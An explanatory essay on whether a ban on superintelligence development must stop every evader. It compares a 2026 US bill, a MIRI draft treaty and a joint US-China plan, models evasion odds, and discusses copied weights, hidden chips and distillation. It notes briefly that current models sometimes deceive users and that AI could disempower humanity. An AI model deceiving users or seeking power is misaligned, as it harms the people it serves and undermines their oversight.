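# Must a ban on AI development succeed every time? Copied software, old chips and what a partial slowdown achieves

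## What a ban would prohibit, and what it takes to build advanced AI

A ban on AI development is a national or international legal prohibition on building AI above a stated capability or amount of training computation. A pause is a ban intended to be temporary. The usual target is superintelligence, which does not yet exist and would surpass humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In late 2025, tens of thousands of researchers, public figures and ordinary citizens signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that developers could build it safely and strong public support for building it. By autumn 2026, a bill to ban it was before the US Congress.

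A common objection to banning AI development is that the ban would fail the first time somebody evaded it. A state, company or private group that carried on despite the ban could copy the software and use some of the millions of chips already sold. How strong this objection is depends on what the ban forbids and what an evader would need to build advanced AI.

### What goes into a model

Building a frontier model, one close to the limit of what is currently possible, takes specialised chips, algorithms, data and skilled people.

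The chips do simple arithmetic in enormous quantities, and a frontier developer needs thousands of them wired together. Few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has around 90 percent of the market for the most advanced logic chips inside them, and only ASML, a Dutch firm, builds the lithography machines needed to make them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives these figures and estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people are able to contribute to frontier research. Algorithms are the methods, such as the design of the network, the procedure that adjusts it, and the techniques for spreading one job over many machines. Data is the text, code, images and worked problems from which the model learns. These inputs can partly substitute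 for one another. A developer with better algorithms or data can reach the same capability on fewer chips, so a ban that restricts only chips gets weaker as methods improve.

Most proposed bans treat training a model differently from running it. A model consists of weights, the hundreds of billions or trillions of numbers that determine how it responds. During training, chips repeatedly pass data through the model, measure how far its output is from the desired output, and adjust the weights slightly. Developers call the long first stage pre-training and any later round post-training. Running the model, which engineers call inference, uses the weights without changing them. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running does, at least with the methods of 2025.

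A ban on training stops new models but leaves existing ones in use, which is acceptable only while the existing ones are safe. Scher and colleagues point out that if someone has already trained a dangerous model, the rules must also cover running models, and that those controls would be more invasive than controls on training.

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI model. Engineers measure the total in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations, and 10²⁵ FLOP is ten trillion trillion of them. The usual unit for hardware speed is the H100-equivalent (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would be as fast as a given collection of chips. One H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in AI work.

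A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. Scher and colleagues would rather limit training by what the finished system can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training. Compute serves as a proxy because a developer can estimate the FLOP in advance.

### The American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, wrote the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026. They announced it on September 3 and introduced it three weeks later, as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and place a temporary pause on a wider class of "advanced" systems.

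*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the permanent ban as covering any system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The summary that accompanied the announcement, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set a lower threshold by including systems that merely match people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so.

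Under either definition, an official would have little to measure before a training run begins. The bill therefore also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Today's models sometimes lie to users despite their developers' best efforts, so under a strict reading of "deceive", the permanent ban could cover systems already on sale.

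The pause would be easier to administer. It would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ integer or floating-point operations, a threshold the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. According to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system during the pause, or deploy one not yet released. The pause would start immediately and end when the department was fully staffed and had set its safety rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before development and get approval before public release.

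Individuals who recklessly break certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could be barred from the AI industry for ten years. For companies, the sponsors propose a "corporate death penalty", meaning forced dissolution (MeriTalk, *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*).

The bill faced long odds in a Republican Congress when it appeared, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), although employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it. The Democrats then won the midterm elections of November 3, which gave them at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The sponsors had wanted the bill to be a top priority if the Democrats won, and Representative Yassamin Ansari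 of Arizona, another of its original backers, has since called for a pause and a ban "on day 1".

Passage still looks unlikely. Both versions are in committee and lapse when the old Congress ends in January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Breaking a filibuster in the Senate takes 60 votes. President Trump could also veto the bill, and he told the United Nations in September, "We will only encourage superintelligence" (Common Dreams, *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*). Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, and the Democrats would fall short even if they all favoured a ban. Other proposals for the new Congress are much narrower, covering reports of safety incidents, audits, and disclosure when AI systems help to build their successors.

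### The MIRI draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American nonprofit known for arguing that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at MIRI published a draft treaty, written out article by article, with a commentary. They say the political will for it does not exist, but the draft is still useful because it spells out what a ban would need if governments wanted to leave as few gaps as possible.

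The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, each with a veto over the technical body that runs the system. The draft sets two main thresholds for training. Training above 10²⁴ FLOP is illegal. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must first submit the code and data for review and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only methods on an approved list. Training below 10²² FLOP is unrestricted. The technical body could make exceptions for things like medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

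A separate cap of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of models that existed before the agreement. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models were already above the 10²⁴ FLOP line, many of them open-weight, meaning anyone can download the weights. Scher and colleagues accept that no government can stop people from using downloaded copies and aim only to prevent large modifications.

The ban would prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. Chips count as together if they share a location or a fast network link, or if their owner connects them to work on one job. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Owners of larger clusters would have 120 days to place them in a facility declared to the technical body. They would still own the chips and could keep running existing models.

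The table below converts the thresholds into hardware requirements. It assumes 8-bit arithmetic and chips running at half their full speed, a rate that Scher and colleagues consider realistic but optimistic. They calculate the times for 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and the other figures are scaled in proportion.

| Training compute | Rule | Time on 16 H100s | H100s needed to finish in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
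| 10²² FLOP | MIRI draft: approval and monitoring above this | 7 days | 1 to 2 |
| 10²³ FLOP | MIRI draft: no further training of old models above this | 10 weeks | 13 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | MIRI draft: no new training above this | 2 years | 130 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | US bill: pause applies from this | 20 years | 1,300 |

The hardware limit makes the 10²⁴ FLOP threshold fairly hard to cross, since someone with 16 unmonitored chips would need two years to do it. It does little to enforce the 10²³ FLOP cap on old models, because the same chips would exceed that in about ten weeks of training a downloaded model.

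The gap between the treaty and the bill is also wide. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. A new model of that size would be illegal under the MIRI draft but would fall below the American bill's threshold. Even a medium-sized company could afford to reach the American threshold, since 1,300 H100s cost roughly $40 million at the 2025 price.

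The most contentious part of the draft restricts research. The restrictions cover methods that would make general-purpose models markedly more capable or cheaper to train, ways of training outside monitored facilities, advances in chip manufacturing for AI, and designs for faster or more efficient AI chips. The technical body would classify such work as either "controlled" research, which may continue under monitoring, or "prohibited" research, which states must not fund, publish, teach or host. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal.

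Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but defend these because better algorithms could still increase capabilities if only compute were capped. Their main precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made certain nuclear information secret from the moment anyone produced it. They acknowledge that American courts have never settled whether that doctrine is constitutional. The government dropped the 1979 case that might have tested it, so an equivalent rule for computer science would also be legally uncertain.

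### Plan A and the talks between Washington and Beijing

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that publishes forecasts of AI development, published a more gradual plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. The United States and China would first slow down together, with verification, and then pause. Each government could see the other keep its word before either gave up very much. But development would continue during the slowdown, so by the time the pause began there would be more capable models and probably more chips. Scher and colleagues give both as reasons for stopping sooner, although they too suggest phasing in their agreement.

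At the end of President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China, with the next exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The two countries did not agree to limit training, and Trump told the United Nations the same week that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI.

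### Three kinds of leakage

Leakage is whatever escapes a ban. It takes three forms, and a measure that works against one can be useless against another.

Software is hard to contain because weights and training code are files, and a new method may fit into a few pages. Copies are easy to make and leave the original in place, so confiscating one does not show that no others exist. The American bill addresses this by forbidding acts, so a person in the United States who fine-tuned a covered model during the pause would commit an offence however they had obtained the file. The MIRI draft does not try to stop the use of weights that are already public, but it caps their further training and tries to prevent the publication of better methods. Plan A's joint slowdown would reduce the supply of new and stronger models to copy, but it cannot recall the old ones.

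Chips may escape control if their owners hide them from an inventory, smugglers carry them over a border, or an unmonitored factory produces more. How many could stay hidden is disputed. Most of the mechanisms in the MIRI draft are meant to prevent this: the register of clusters, the tracking of new chips from the factory onward, and a presumption against selling any to states that have not joined. Plan A depends on verification between Washington and Beijing, which has to address the same problem in the two countries that matter most. The American bill is weaker on this point. According to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would make export controls part of a national policy of preventing superintelligence abroad, but controls on future exports do nothing about chips that have already left the country.

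Developers can evade a ban by moving work to places it does not cover, often without moving any object across a border. Chinese developers barred from buying certain American chips had been renting time on them in data centres in other countries, until the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule on November 16, 2026, to address the loophole. Scher and colleagues anticipate a harder case, in which a company in one country hires an employee in a second to operate chips in a third. Under their text, every state involved is responsible for stopping its part of the work.

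The American bill is weakest here because it binds only those whom American law can reach. It would require the new department to work with the State Department towards international agreements. Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the tech industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. Plan A would include the country with the strongest rival developers but leave out developers elsewhere. Scher and colleagues expect that an American-Chinese agreement without worldwide enforcement would eventually fail because of the next closest developers.

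## The argument that one evader is enough

The American bill, the MIRI draft and Plan A leave different gaps, but many critics think the differences hardly matter, because one evader would be enough to defeat any of the three proposals.

### The premises

In its strongest form the argument has four premises:

1. Some actor will try to build the prohibited AI in spite of the ban.
2. Some attempt will escape notice for long enough to finish.
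3. The software and chips within that actor's reach will suffice.
4. One success undoes the purpose of the ban.

It follows that the ban has to stop every evader, because a single success would defeat it. Few bans on anything valuable have had a perfect record, so the critics conclude that this one would fail too.

Even a cautious government that sincerely supported the ban could start a covert project because it suspected a rival of having one. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, the group behind the draft treaty, describes a version of the objection in which this fear prevents the ban from starting, because countries in the lead expect less cautious countries to overtake them if they stop.

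If one evader's success would be decisive, superintelligence differs from most things that governments forbid. A smuggled shipment of heroin does harm, but drug laws remain as useful as before. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive wars, cyberattacks and oppression made worse by AI, but could not reverse its disempowerment by AI systems. The premise that makes the objection so damaging therefore comes from supporters of a ban. Someone who expects superintelligence to be manageable has less reason to think that one success would be decisive, and less reason to want a ban.

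A weakness of this argument is that the same project must both stay hidden and have enough chips to succeed. A few people with a dozen chips can hide easily but may never have enough hardware, while a state project with a hundred thousand chips has plenty of hardware but is much harder to hide. Whether any project can do both depends on the technology and can change as methods improve.

### From Bill Joy to the present debate

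This dispute began long before large language models. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, started its best-known round with a magazine essay, *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). He worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, including robots more intelligent than people. Building nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information. He thought the new technologies would require neither large facilities nor rare materials, and the ideas behind them "can be freely copied", so individuals and small groups could cause disasters with knowledge alone.

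An opponent of bans could have written those sentences, but Joy supported restrictions. He thought defences against these technologies would come too late or be as dangerous as the threats themselves. The only realistic course he saw was "relinquishment", meaning limits on development of the most dangerous technologies and on the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

Joy expected verification to be difficult but possible. It would take inspections on an unprecedented scale, online as well as at physical sites, and scientists willing to report their colleagues. He also observed that verification gets harder the more forbidden work resembles legitimate work. This makes a ban on AI harder to verify, since developers train permitted and prohibited models on the same kinds of chips with much the same code.

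The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil replied the same year in *Promise and Peril* (2000) that abandoning broad fields of technology would only push them underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have a monopoly on the expertise. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) went further, arguing that only a worldwide totalitarian system could stop progress, and that even this would probably fail to avert the danger because secret work would continue and responsible researchers would lack the tools to develop defences. Kurzweil pointed to computer viruses, which a largely unregulated industry had kept under control because knowledge of them was widespread.

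Kurzweil claimed that somebody will evade the ban, and that a ban makes the eventual outcome worse by letting the wrong people develop the technology first. The second claim would count even against a ban that caused a long delay, but it holds only if responsible developers would otherwise be first and could then protect everyone else. Kurzweil himself gave a reason to doubt that they could provide this protection in the case of AI. He wrote that intelligence is inherently impossible to control, and that strategies devised for controlling nanotechnology would not work on it.

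The two men disagreed less than this suggests. Kurzweil accepted what he called fine-grained relinquishment, such as a proposed guideline that nanotechnologists not build devices able to reproduce themselves in the natural environment. A ban on superintelligence that still allows AI for drug discovery and self-driving cars looks more like that guideline than like giving up a whole field, although Kurzweil did not propose such a ban.

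So far, Joy has been wrong about the facilities, since building a frontier model still takes thousands of specialised chips. Anyone making the one-evader argument today therefore has to explain how the evader would get the chips as well as the software.

In *Why regulating AI is a losing battle*, Devin McCormick (2024), an analyst at the Libertas Institute, an American think tank, argued that US export controls were ineffective. He quoted Mark Zuckerberg's remark that it is relatively easy to steal models that fit on a thumb drive, and cited press reports that Chinese companies were getting restricted chips through smugglers and front companies. But he also wrote that hardware bans "may slow down some aspects of AI development", which is a large concession if a ban is meant to slow development.

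Supporters of a ban have mostly disputed the premise that somebody will try. Miotti (2026) argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI make the same case at more length in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the companion site to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that some government might gamble if it saw a 95 percent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. But they think those odds are badly wrong, and that a leader who understood the real odds would be as unwilling to build superintelligence as to start a nuclear war.

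This reply depends on persuading leaders that disaster is close to certain, since leaders who are merely worried may still take the gamble. Many AI researchers do not believe disaster is that likely. Besides persuasion, Yudkowsky and Soares want monitoring, and they would accept military force against a state that refused to stop.

The MIRI Technical Governance Team puts more weight on hardware. In its view, an agreement can work without every country joining, as long as its members control advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. Someone outside the agreement may still want to build superintelligence, but the team questions whether they could get the computing power to do it.

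### Weakest links and total effort

Economists have studied when one weak participant can spoil things for everyone. A public good is something that nobody can be prevented from enjoying and that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished three rules for how individual contributions combine into the amount that everyone gets:

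- Under the summation rule, everyone gets the total of all contributions.
- Under the weakest-link rule, everyone gets the smallest single contribution, in the way that a sea wall protects a town only up to the height of its lowest stretch.
- Under the best-shot rule, everyone gets the largest single contribution.

The economist Scott Barrett applied these rules to countries in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). Cutting greenhouse gases follows the summation rule, since the atmosphere responds to total emissions. Small countries can stay out without doing much damage, and Anomaly's *Book Review* (2009) of Barrett's later book *Why Cooperate?* gives Monaco and Montenegro as examples. Eradicating a disease follows the weakest-link rule because one country that fails to eliminate it can reinfect the rest. The polio vaccines were a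 best-shot good, developed in the United States and used all over the world.

Superintelligence would also be a best-shot product, though possibly a terrible one. If one developer built it, everyone would have to live with the consequences, however restrained the other developers had been. The critics are therefore right that preventing it permanently is a weakest-link problem.

Weakest-link problems can sometimes be solved. Hirshleifer showed that people undersupply a public good less severely under the weakest-link rule than under summation, and the laboratory experiments in Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989) supported the theory. Nobody can rely on other people's efforts, because anyone who shirks lowers the amount that everyone gets, including themselves. The world eradicated smallpox with about $100 million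 in outside help, although Barrett stresses that the campaign nearly failed.

These results assume that every participant wants the good in question. The test in Barrett's analysis of eradication is whether the last country with the disease would gain by eliminating it after every other country has done so. If it would, the countries only need to coordinate. If it would rather not eliminate the disease, they face a prisoners' dilemma, in which all would be better off if everyone cooperated but each does better by leaving the work to the others.

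Whether an AI ban is a coordination problem or a prisoners' dilemma depends on whether the last state would still want to abstain once all the others had stopped. Yudkowsky and Soares say it would, because they expect superintelligence to kill its builders along with everyone else. But a government that believed it could control the system would see a chance to become its sole owner. The same ban could therefore pose different problems for different governments, depending on how dangerous each believed superintelligence to be.

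Agreements about what states ought not to do, which Barrett calls "mutual restraint" in *Why Cooperate?*, usually need enforcement. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries outside it and paid poorer countries inside it. Barrett argues that a punishment must be severe enough to make cheating unattractive, but not so harmful to the countries imposing it that they would back down. Refusing to sell chips to a country outside the ban might meet that condition, although the sellers would lose revenue.

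The comparison with smallpox fails in two ways, one of which favours the critics. Countries can stop vaccinating once a disease is eradicated, but the ability to build superintelligence does not disappear after a few years of restraint, so enforcement has to continue for as long as the ban does.

Another difference between eradicating smallpox and banning AI development favours the ban's supporters. Smallpox could circulate in the poorest country, but nobody can train a frontier model without chips. Countries with strong controls can therefore compensate for another country's weak ones by keeping hardware out of its reach, which would be impossible in a pure weakest-link problem. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (Cornes, 2007) treats Hirshleifer's weakest-link rule as the extreme case of a wider class of "weaker-link" goods, for which the smallest contributions matter most but the others still count.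 A ban belongs in that wider class. If the aim is to postpone superintelligence, the problem looks more like one of total effort, since each confiscated cluster or refused shipment can add some time even if another country does nothing.

### Why small chances add up

A simple calculation shows both how strong the one-evader argument is and where it stops working. Suppose that n actors could each evade the ban, and that each has the same chance p of succeeding in any given year. If their efforts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

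1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The average wait for a success, in years, is 1 divided by that result.

The yearly chance p combines the first three premises. Suppose an actor has a 20 percent chance of making an attempt in a given year, an attempt has a 40 percent chance of staying hidden for long enough, and a hidden attempt has a 25 percent chance of having enough software and chips. Multiplying the three gives a p of 2 percent. If better detection cut the chance of staying hidden from 40 to 10 percent, p would fall to 0.5 percent. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the true ones.

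| Capable actors | Yearly chance for each | Chance of a success in one year | Chance within ten years | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 33% | 98% | 3 years |
| 20 | 0.5% | 9.5% | 63% | 10.5 years |
| 5 | 2% | 9.6% | 64% | 10.4 years |
| 5 | 0.5% | 2.5% | 22% | 40 years |

If twenty actors each have a 2 percent chance a year of evading the ban, it lasts only about three years on average. This is why the critics' argument is so persuasive, and why a supporter cannot answer it by saying that any particular evader would probably fail. But the table also shows that imperfect enforcement can achieve a lot. Cutting each actor's chance to 0.5 percent raises the average to more than ten years. Reducing the number of capable actors from twenty to five has almost the same effect, and doing both raises the average to forty years.

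The assumption of independence is doubtful because the same event could help many evaders at once. Suppose that in nine years out of ten each of the twenty actors has a 0.5 percent chance of success, but in the tenth year somebody leaks an efficient training method and each actor's chance rises to 15.5 percent. The average is still 2 percent, but the chance of at least one success in a year falls from 33 to about 18 percent because the successes are concentrated in leak years. In a leak year, however, about three actors can be expected to succeed, and an enforcement agency that could handle one covert project might not cope with three. Actors can also react to one another. Catching one evader might deter others, and rumours of a covert project might prompt a rival to start its own.

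Real actors would also have different chances. If one powerful state had a 40 percent chance and the other nineteen had none, the average would again be 2 percent, but the yearly risk would be 40 percent instead of 33. In that case, a government that spread its inspectors evenly over twenty suspects would waste most of them.

The assumption that p stays constant matters even more. Better algorithms and more hidden chips would raise it over time, and experience with inspections could lower it. If twenty actors each start at 0.5 percent and their chance doubles every two years, the average wait for the first success is about 4.4 years instead of 10.5. If their chance halves every two years, the probability that any of them ever succeeds is only about 29 percent. Someone is therefore certain to succeed eventually if the yearly risk stays above some minimum, but may never succeed if enforcement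 improves faster than evasion.

### Three standards of success

People who disagree about whether a ban would "work" often have different standards in mind. A ban could aim to prevent every violation, to make a violation less likely over some period, or to delay the first successful one.

The one-evader argument is very strong against a ban that has to prevent every violation for ever. If the yearly risk of a violation is fixed, however small, the chance of a perfect record shrinks towards zero as the years pass. Even to have a 90 percent chance of preventing every violation by twenty actors for just fifty years, a ban would have to keep each actor's yearly chance of violating it to about one in ten thousand.

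Even if one evader is enough, a ban could still make a violation less likely. In the example with twenty actors, better detection reduced the chance that at least one would succeed within ten years from 98 to 63 percent. That is a large improvement, though 63 percent is still bad for anyone who expects superintelligence to cause human extinction. Societies judge most laws by whether they reduce violations, and hardly anyone thinks laws against murder are pointless because some murders still happen.

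The argument also does not show that a ban fails to delay superintelligence. In the same example, the average wait rose from three years to more than ten. Without a ban, companies could build superintelligence openly as soon as they knew how, so a ban that lasts even three years beyond that point delays it. If an evader succeeds in the eleventh year, the ban stops being useful, but people will already have had ten years without superintelligence, and the value of those years depends on how they used them.

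A single successful evasion defeats the ban's purpose only if that purpose is permanent prevention. A critic can still object that the drawbacks of delay outweigh its benefits, or agree with Kurzweil that a later success by a worse actor is more dangerous than an earlier one by a better actor. Both objections deserve answers, but they require evidence about those drawbacks and about who would be likely to evade the ban. They do not follow merely from the fact that somebody will probably evade it one day.

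In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, another page on the companion site, Yudkowsky and Soares of MIRI answer "No." They write that researchers would probably find much more efficient methods with enough time, or that a rogue actor might eventually get around the ban. They care about how much time humanity can gain, and would like to use it to increase human intelligence through biotechnology, so that more capable researchers could attempt the transition to superintelligence safely. They expect this to take decades.

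*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* suggests that eighty years, about the time since the first atomic bombs, might well be enough. That is a later-date standard, but a very ambitious one. For an average wait of eighty years against twenty equally capable actors, each actor's yearly chance of success would have to be about 0.06 percent, or one in 1,600. Even then, there would be a fifty-fifty chance that at least one would succeed within the first 55 years. With only five capable actors, each one's yearly chance could be about one in 400.

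## Software that can be copied and hidden

An evader's chance of success depends partly on how much of the work others have already done and left available. Anyone with access can copy published methods, training code, data, and the weights of finished models, but some of this software would help an evader far more than the rest.

### Methods, code and data

A published method can fit in a short document. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind nearly all language models, is about a dozen pages long, and AI researchers everywhere know its contents, so no government could recall it. Encryption, which scrambles a file so that only someone with the key can read it, would help researchers share a new method in secret but makes no difference to one that is already public. Someone evading a ban could use a published method to skip years of research, but would still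 have to do all the work of building the system.

The AI Futures Project's Plan A separates ideas that spread easily, such as a new network design, from improvements that do not, such as huge libraries of practice tasks or software tuned to particular chips. It proposes that regulators steer companies towards the improvements that are hard to copy. But the plan also requires developers to publish their research, including methods that the participating governments consider too dangerous to use. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objects that these unused methods would accumulate, and that a country breaking the agreement could use them almost immediately.

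Training code is the program that carries out a training method. Andrej Karpathy's nanoGPT, which was written for teaching, trains a small language model with about 600 lines of code. A frontier developer's code is far longer because it has to keep thousands of chips working on one job and recover when some of them break. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, when it trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 H100s. Even so, the code is only text, so it would fit on a thumb drive, and encryption would hide it from anyone who found the drive.

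Insiders are the obvious way for private code to get out. In January 2026, a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Over about a year, he had copied confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI supercomputers to a personal account. Even after a conviction, no court can establish that every copy is gone.

Other developers give much of their code away. The Beijing start-up Moonshot AI published its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 along with the weights, a technical report and key parts of its training infrastructure, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Someone evading a ban can therefore start from tested code as well as from papers.

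Data takes up the most space. FineWeb, a collection of web text that Hugging Face published in 2024, contains about 15 trillion tokens (pieces of words) and occupies 44 terabytes. It fits on two or three large hard drives, and anyone may download it. Encrypting such a collection would hide little, since possessing ordinary web text is not suspicious.

Training environments are harder to obtain. Each is a simulated task with an automatic check, such as a faulty program and tests that it must pass once fixed. The model attempts the task many times, and training reinforces whatever led to success. Leading developers keep most of their environments private, so an evader would have to steal them, write new ones or get an existing model to write them. Even companies that publish their weights usually do not release their data and training methods, as CafeF's *AI mở Trung Quốc đã đuổi kịp Mỹ chưa?*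 (2026) points out.

### Weights

Weights matter most to the one-evader argument, because whoever has them gets the result of a training run without paying for it. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026, and made the weights available for anyone to download on November 4. *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily Online, 2026) describes it as the largest open model in the world. According to CafeF, it has 2.8 trillion weights in a file of about 1.56 terabytes. That file fits on a pocket-sized drive and takes about three and a half hours to download over a one-gigabit connection.

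Once a model's weights have been released, nobody can recall every copy. By July 2026, people had downloaded Chinese open-weight language models more than 10 billion times, according to Xinhua, although that figure must include many repeat downloads. A closed model can be withdrawn because it runs on servers that its developer controls. The US government abruptly withdrew Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026). It could not have done the same to Kimi K3 after the release of the weights.

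Weights also leak. In February 2023, Meta gave its first LLaMA models to approved researchers, and within about a week someone posted the weights publicly. In January 2024, a compressed copy of a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive said an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. Both leaks seem to have come through people with authorised access, so better defences against hackers might not have stopped them.

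Encryption makes a hidden copy harder to identify. An inspector who seized an encrypted drive could not tell whether it held a model or a film collection, and anyone who intercepted the file in transit could not read it. Encryption hides much less once the model is running. Some newer AI chips can shield their memory even from the data centre's operators, but the operators can still see that the chips are there and drawing power. Encryption also helps developers, because a thief who takes an encrypted copy without the key cannot run it.

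Running K3.1 Pro takes a server with about eight of Nvidia's data-centre chips, far more than most people have at home. Each chip would need nearly 200 gigabytes of memory to hold its share of the file, and an H100 has 80. Even the 16 H100s that the MIRI draft would allow outside a monitored site have only about 1.3 terabytes together, too little to hold the whole file. Their owner would have to compress the model further or keep part of it in slower memory.

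Running many copies of a model takes much more computing capacity than running one. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. Someone evading the ban who wanted thousands of copies to do research would face the same shortage.

### How far open-weight models lag

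The closer a downloaded model is to the frontier, the more it helps an evader. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, compared open-weight and closed models from January 1 to May 28, 2026, using an index that combines scores from many tests. For each day, it found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average lag was four months, or six months if the open-weight model must score higher than the model it is catching up with.

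Estimates from late 2026 vary more. The engineer Sebastian Raschka measures how long before the release of a model's weights a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on a fixed index. By his count, reported in HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published it, and most open-weight models have been two to six months behind.

Other measures are less favorable to Chinese models. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that K3.1 Pro scores 47 on the current index of Artificial Analysis, an independent evaluator, while the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scores 65. The article estimates that the lag of Chinese models could grow to nine months as the United States restricts chip rentals and American developers make their models harder to imitate. In cybersecurity, the best open-weight model is GLM-5.3,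 made by the Chinese company Z.ai. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places it six to seven months behind closed models.

The longer estimates are probably closer to the truth, because developers can tune a model to do well on public tests but not on private ones. *How far behind are open models* compared the two kinds of test and found that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI has the same concern and adds that closed developers sometimes hold back their most capable models, which would also make the measured lag too short. In November the research firm SemiAnalysis published results, reported by CafeF, for tasks in fields such as finance, law and cybersecurity. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 12 percent of the tasks, compared with 5.4 percent for the open-weight DeepSeek 4.1 Flash and 2.7 percent for GLM-5.3.

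Even a nine-month lag is short, and it is the critics' best evidence on software. If a ban had started in early December 2026, an evader could have begun with a model as good as the best ones of March 2026, even by the longest of these estimates.

### Learning from a model's answers

A developer that cannot get a model's weights can still train on its answers. In distillation, the developer puts questions to a strong "teacher" model, selects the useful answers and trains a "student" model to produce similar ones. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, The Straits Times). In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model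 translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

Distillation is not illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. Sources disagree about how much it has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, including better engineering and algorithms. Anthropic attributes the small gap to talent, loopholes in export controls and distillation. It competes with Chinese developers and has long supported export controls, so it has an interest in blaming loopholes and distillation.

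Illicitly distilled models are also unlikely to keep the teacher model's safety restrictions, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, which warns that the danger multiplies if somebody then publishes the student model's weights. If a ban left today's closed models on sale because their developers had made them safe enough, its drafters would therefore have to consider what other people could extract from those models.

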